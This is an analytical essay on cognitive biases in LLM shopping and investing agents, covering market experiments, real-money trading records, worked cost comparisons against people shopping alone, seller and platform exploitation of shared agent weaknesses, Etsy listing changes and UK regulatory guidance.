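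A price near 14 can also be weak evidence that the agents are rational. In the markets of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the agents' portfolios were worth practically the same throughout, which suggests that the agents hardly traded. When no buyer and seller agreed, the reported price was the midpoint between their offers, so agents that all repeated the number in their instructions would appear perfectly rational.

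A bubble also doesn't prove that the traders are biased. Buying at 18 makes sense for an agent that expects to sell at 20. Ouyang and Sui found more of this reasoning in the agents' written plans when prices were high. The strategy can't work for everyone, because whoever holds the shares at the end gets 14 per share.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models in a different market, where agents forecast the price. Five models formed bubbles, three stayed near the fundamental value, and seven did neither. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the fundamental value of 60 every time. The reasoning model o3-mini consistently formed bubbles, so training in step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably prevent them.

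### Caution that suits someone else

An agent can be free of all these errors and still invest badly for its principal, because its attitude to risk may differ from hers. A common approximation in finance gives the best share of savings to hold in stocks as

share in stocks = extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Suppose stocks return an average of 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). Someone with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.05 ÷ (2 × 0.04) = 62.5% in stocks, and someone with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 25%. Both allocations are rational, and an agent that always chose 25%, no matter how the funds were described, would pass every test for framing effects.

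The same approximation puts a price on a mismatch. With $10,000 to invest, it gives:

| User's risk aversion | Agent holds in stocks | User should hold | Cost to the user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 62.5% | $56 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 25% | $141 |

The cost of a wrong portfolio is the sure payment that would make up for it. In this example, the cost is higher when an agent is too bold for a cautious user than when it is too cautious for a bold user. The cautious user would be better off with no stocks than with 62.5% in stocks.

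Models can differ widely in how much they invest. In the chart experiment, models saw the same 1,000 stocks and had no information about a user. Estimates by Bini and colleagues imply that Claude 3 Opus invested about 32% of its money on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 67%. Different forecasts could explain part of the gap. The experiment with harmlessness training showed that tuning can also make a model more cautious. A user who switches to a newer model may therefore get a different portfolio even if her own views and preferences haven't changed.

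### Remembered prices and real money

Old prices are a poor test of an investing agent if the model has memorized them. An agent may pick the best stocks of 2017 because its training data showed which companies did well. Chen, Green and colleagues removed company names to prevent this, and also ran contests with returns from after GPT-4o's training data ended. The weight on the latest week was 25.6 in these contests and 23.3 in similar ones from 2023. Memorization therefore doesn't explain the extrapolation, and would more likely hide such errors because the model could reproduce the right answer.

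Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that their models' training data probably also described this type of market and the bubbles it produces. They argue that patterns arising from the interaction of many agents can't be mere recitation. However, agents trained on the same accounts of boom and crash could reproduce that pattern together.

Nobody lost money through a model's choices in any of these experiments. Simulated markets also leave out most of the fees, taxes and delays of real ones. The largest record with real money comes from a company that runs trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents traded highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. A second group of agents, about 100 at a time, traded crypto futures from June to August.

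Of the agents' positions, 43.2% were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, but 49.3% of those ended in a loss. This is not the disposition effect, in which investors sell their winners too soon, and it may not be a bias at all. A randomly moving price that has risen 3% is as likely to end below that level as above it, and when prices are volatile, most of the positions that end below it end in a loss. With fees added, chance alone could produce a figure near 49.3%. Barton and colleagues also calculate that a simple rule for closing positions automatically would have earned 0.39% more per position, which is better evidence of a fault, provided they didn't choose the rule's limits after seeing the results.

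When several leading models were given the same 416 recorded situations, the quality of their decisions didn't differ detectably, although some model families changed their choices between runs much more often than others. Longer trials would help, but they might have to be impractically long. Suppose a bias costs a user 2 percentage points of return a year, and the account's annual return typically varies by 20 points. The average loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 years. If the account were compared with one that held nearly the same investments without the bias, and the difference between their returns varied by only 5 points a year, it would still take about 25 years.

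## Is a biased agent worse than a person choosing alone?

An agent can fall short of the rational standard and still serve its user well, because the alternative is usually that the user does the work herself, with biases of her own. The argument against delegating has four premises:

1. Agents depart from rational choice in predictable ways.
2. These departures cost the principal something by her own standard.
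3. She would have done better alone.
4. Sellers can learn the pattern and exploit it.

If the first three are true, she should do her own shopping. The fourth means delegating will get more expensive as more people do it.

The first premise has the most evidence. Researchers have measured framing, anchoring and sensitivity to labels in dozens of models, though the effects vary widely in size and few tests cover the models that people shop with now. The second premise has less evidence because most experiments count choices, and converting choices into money requires assumptions. For example, the estimate that a best-seller label costs a user of Claude Sonnet 4 about $3 per purchase depends on such assumptions. *Project Deal* measured dollars, but it compared a stronger agent with a weaker one, not an agent with a person.

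The third premise is mostly an assumption. Most models did worse than people in part of the prize game from Cherep and colleagues, but models and people paid the same price for searching. The game therefore leaves out the main reason to delegate, which is that an agent's search takes almost none of its user's time.

### What fifty offers are worth

Suppose that many shops sell equally good frying pans at prices spread evenly between $40 and $80. The cheapest of n randomly chosen offers costs, on average,

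40 + 40 ÷ (n + 1)

dollars, which is $50 for three offers and $40.78 for fifty. A woman shopping alone compares three, and her agent compares fifty. In each case one pan has a badge that says nothing about its quality. She buys the pan with the badge 10% of the time and the cheapest pan otherwise, while the agent buys the one with the badge 30% of the time. If the badge is on a random pan, which costs $60 on average, the average prices are

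alone: 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $60 = $51.00

agent: 0.7 × $40.78 + 0.3 × $60 = $46.55

The agent is three times as biased and still saves her $4.45.

Sellers don't hand out badges at random, though. If the badge is always on the most expensive pan, a wider search also exposes the agent to higher prices, since on average the most expensive of fifty pans costs $79.22 and the most expensive of three costs $70. She would then pay $52.00 choosing alone and $52.31 through the agent.

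Counting her time reverses the result again. If she takes six minutes to examine an offer and her time is worth $20 an hour, each offer costs her $2. She is right to stop at three offers, because a fourth would lower the best price she finds by only $2 on average. Instructing the agent and approving the purchase takes her three minutes, which costs her $1.

| Badge on the most expensive pan | Alone | Agent |
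|---|---|---|
| Price only, agent follows the badge 30% of the time | $52.00 | $52.31 |
| Price and time, agent follows the badge 30% of the time | $58.00 | $53.31 |
| Price and time, agent follows the badge 50% of the time | $58.00 | $61.00 |

When the shopper's time is counted, the agent is the better choice as long as it follows the badge in less than about 42% of purchases. Fatigue would raise that threshold, because checking each further offer takes a tired shopper more effort. The threshold is lower for someone who enjoys shopping. If only three shops sell the pan, the agent's wider search has no benefit. The agent then pays $56 on average while the shopper pays $52, and it is still the better choice only because it saves her time worth $5.

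The weakest assumption here is that the agent compares all fifty offers. In Microsoft's simulated market, agents often took the first proposal they received, and longer lists of results left customers worse off. An agent that bought the first pan it found would pay $60 on average and do worse than the woman in every row of the table.

### Can a model correct its user's biases?

The best evidence on this question is about AI that advises people, not AI that chooses for them. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, gave hypothetical problems to 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. The first had no help. The second could chat with an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send that assistant at least one message before answering.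 The fourth had to message a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

The table shows how much the biasing feature changed people's answers, without the assistant and with the required chat.

| Bias | What people did | No assistant | Required chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Kept a worse meeting room more often after paying $300 for it instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
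| Outcome bias | Switched to a less reliable airport route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Guessed more daily US births after seeing 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect | Gave up a cheap magazine subscription when a plainly worse third offer appeared | 10 points | 30 points |

The anchoring index fell from about 0.48 to 0.04 with the assistant, but the assistant may have known the answer. After the low anchor, the median guess was about 600 without the assistant and about 8,800 with it, close to the true figure of 9,900.

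The assistant strengthened the decoy effect because its advice was inconsistent. With only two subscriptions on offer, it could warn that the expensive one was there as an anchor, which pushed people towards the cheap one. When the decoy was added, it identified the trick but still recommended the expensive subscription as the most logical choice.

The optional chat reduced anchoring but had no significant effect on sunk costs or outcome bias, and the reflective version didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. When BIT removed the assistant and posed new sunk-cost and decoy problems, the groups didn't differ. People apparently benefited from the assistant's answers without learning to avoid the errors on their own.

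A model can help in this way even if it is biased itself. When Chandramouli and Gernand tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, its choices changed depending on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. But the results in the table are less certain than they look, because 94% of the people without the assistant finished the survey, compared with only 70% of those required to chat with it. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

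### One weakness, a million purchases

People make different mistakes, so a sales trick that works on one shopper may fail on another, but users of the same agent share its mistakes. Suppose a seller can spend $50,000 to find wording that makes a susceptible buyer pay $3 more, in a market with a million purchases a year. If the wording works on 1% of human shoppers, the seller earns an extra $30,000, which is less than the wording cost to find. If a fifth of the purchases go through one agent and the wording works on that agent, the seller earns an extra $600,000.

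Finding the wording is also easier, because a seller can try thousands of drafts on a model without waiting for customers. In a simple version of this, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) simulated sales of eight mousepads with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, then showed the results to a second copy of GPT-4.1 acting for one of the sellers. The second copy proposed a new title for that seller's product, using only features the listing already mentioned.

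Shared errors also remove a protection that careful shoppers give careless ones. When some people ignore the badge and buy the $38 pan, a shop that overcharges for the $55 pan loses sales. If most orders come from one agent that follows badges, the shop loses very few sales.

The same uniformity makes a weakness easier to fix, because a developer who finds it can correct it for every user at once. Agents also aren't perfectly uniform. Their answers vary between runs, and in ABxLab one sentence about the user could nearly cancel the effect of a label.

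### When the platform learns too

A marketplace controls more than any seller because it decides the order in which products appear. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated six sellers, one platform and one AI buyer. The platform chose how much sellers' payments counted in the ranking, which product got a badge, and whether to add a decoy. The sellers chose how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. Each learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. The paper defines the consumer's benefit as the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

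| Who learns | Consumer's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest sellers, ranking by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers acting alone made consumers better off, because the makers of better products earned more per sale and could afford more persuasion. The harm came through the ranking, and consumers still lost 29.4% when position bias was the only bias left on.

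The AI buyer in this market is a formula, not a language model:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The higher a product's score, the more likely the buyer is to choose it. The bonuses are 1.30 for first place, 1.20 for a badge, 0.40 for a decoy and up to 1.50 for an aggressive description. Affonso based these on published experiments, but the badge figure comes from studies of people. The loss depends heavily on the sizes chosen:

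| Size of all biases, relative to the main version | Consumer loss |
|---|---|
| None | about 0% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% |
| 0.6 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 37.1% |
| 1.5 | 19.7% |

A more serious problem with the formula is that quality and price together change the score by only about 0.05 across the six products. Without any bonuses, the buyer would choose the best product about 17% of the time, barely more than the one in six expected from chance. The consumer's benefit would be about 0.14, less than the 0.191 that consumers get when the platform and the sellers both exploit the biases. In the fair market, the buyer chooses well mainly because its biases steer it to whatever the platform ranks first. An unbiased buyer therefore loses "about 0%" only because its choices are already nearly random and can't be made much worse.

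Most of the models in ABxLab responded strongly to ratings, so the simulation's 37.1% loss is a poor forecast for real agents. The simulation is better evidence that a paid ranking can make a harmless bias expensive. It doesn't test the third premise, because it includes no person shopping unaided, but it suggests that occasional human checks achieve little. When the consumer overrode the agent in 10% of purchases and took the best product, the loss fell only to 33.7%. Overriding half of the purchases reduced it to 15.1%.

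### Six million Etsy listings

Real sellers may already be adapting. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, analysed over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. About 1.06 million dated from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 5 million from after it. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each listing. Frey and Ethayarajh then trained a small Llama model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without. The information that a model can use in a listing, measured in bits, is

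log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

If the text raises the probability that the Llama model gives to the actual decision from 50% to 100%, it contains 1 bit, the highest possible average here. The older listings averaged 0.645 bits and the newer ones 0.788 bits, which closes 40% of the gap to 1 bit. This means the probability that the model typically gave to the actual decision rose from about 78% to about 86%.

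More information doesn't necessarily increase sales, because it can also make a rejection easier to predict. For example, "junk" was one of the words that made decisions more predictable, but no seller would add it to persuade an agent to buy.

Sellers may simply have begun to describe their goods better. Frey and Ethayarajh offer several pieces of evidence against this innocent reading:

- In a survey, people's choices became no more predictable from the newer listings. The change was −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014.
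- When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings without changing the facts, usable information rose by only 0.019 bits, so polished AI prose can't explain the increase.
- Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no change over the same period.

This evidence counts more against better style as the explanation for the increase than against better facts. A seller who adds "blue, 350 ml, dishwasher safe" to a mug's description helps a model that reads only text, while a human buyer may already see most of this in the photos. The survey also relied on people's own estimates of how predictable their choices were. If added facts explain the increase, the agents' users probably benefit.

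The timing is only partly consistent with sellers adapting to agents. Usable information jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, before ChatGPT could read live listings, and then declined. It rose again after ChatGPT Search, which can read them, launched in October 2024. Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that sellers meant to influence agents or that ChatGPT caused the change. The fourth premise is plausible because sellers can learn what influences a model's choices and listings have changed in ways that models can use, but the study doesn't show that any buyer lost money.

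### Who bears the loss, and who can check

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is clearer about how companies must behave than about who pays for a bad choice. In one of its examples, a service whose agent recommends the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

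Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the UK on November 24. The CMA (2026) responded that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limits and let users easily control what it does on its own. Their terms must not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong, and Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. These protections don't guarantee a good purchase. If an honestly described agent follows its instructions and buys the $55 pan when the $38 one was just as good, the user will probably bear the $17 loss.

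Other regulators take a similar approach. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) consists of the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal agents, and the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents in financial services. But in April the forum had warned that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). In November the regulators wrote to ministers that companies' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open", as Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score*.

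Users can't detect most biases from their own purchases. Reliably detecting that a badge raises a product's share of choices from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 trials with the badge and 1,600 without. A user can still check whether the agent searches properly by occasionally comparing three offers herself. If the agent compares fifty offers and both sample the same market at random, her best offer should beat the agent's only about 6% of the time. She can also ask the agent for the cheapest suitable product it rejected and why it rejected it. The CMA advises users to check regularly what the agent is allowed to do without approval.

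Before each release, a developer can run thousands of matched trials that vary the order, badges and wording, which a user can't do. The developer should repeat the trials later on new pages, because sellers may have adapted to the model since the first test. It can also track what share of real purchases goes to products with badges or to those listed first.

A regulator can make test purchases through the agents, ask marketplaces how payments affect their rankings, and examine companies' records. The law firm Ashurst lists audit logs among the safeguards the CMA has identified, along with accepting liability for the agent's actions and requiring users to confirm high-risk ones. A log can reveal a biased choice only if it includes the offers the agent rejected. A record of the $55 purchase alone wouldn't show that the $38 pan was on the same page.
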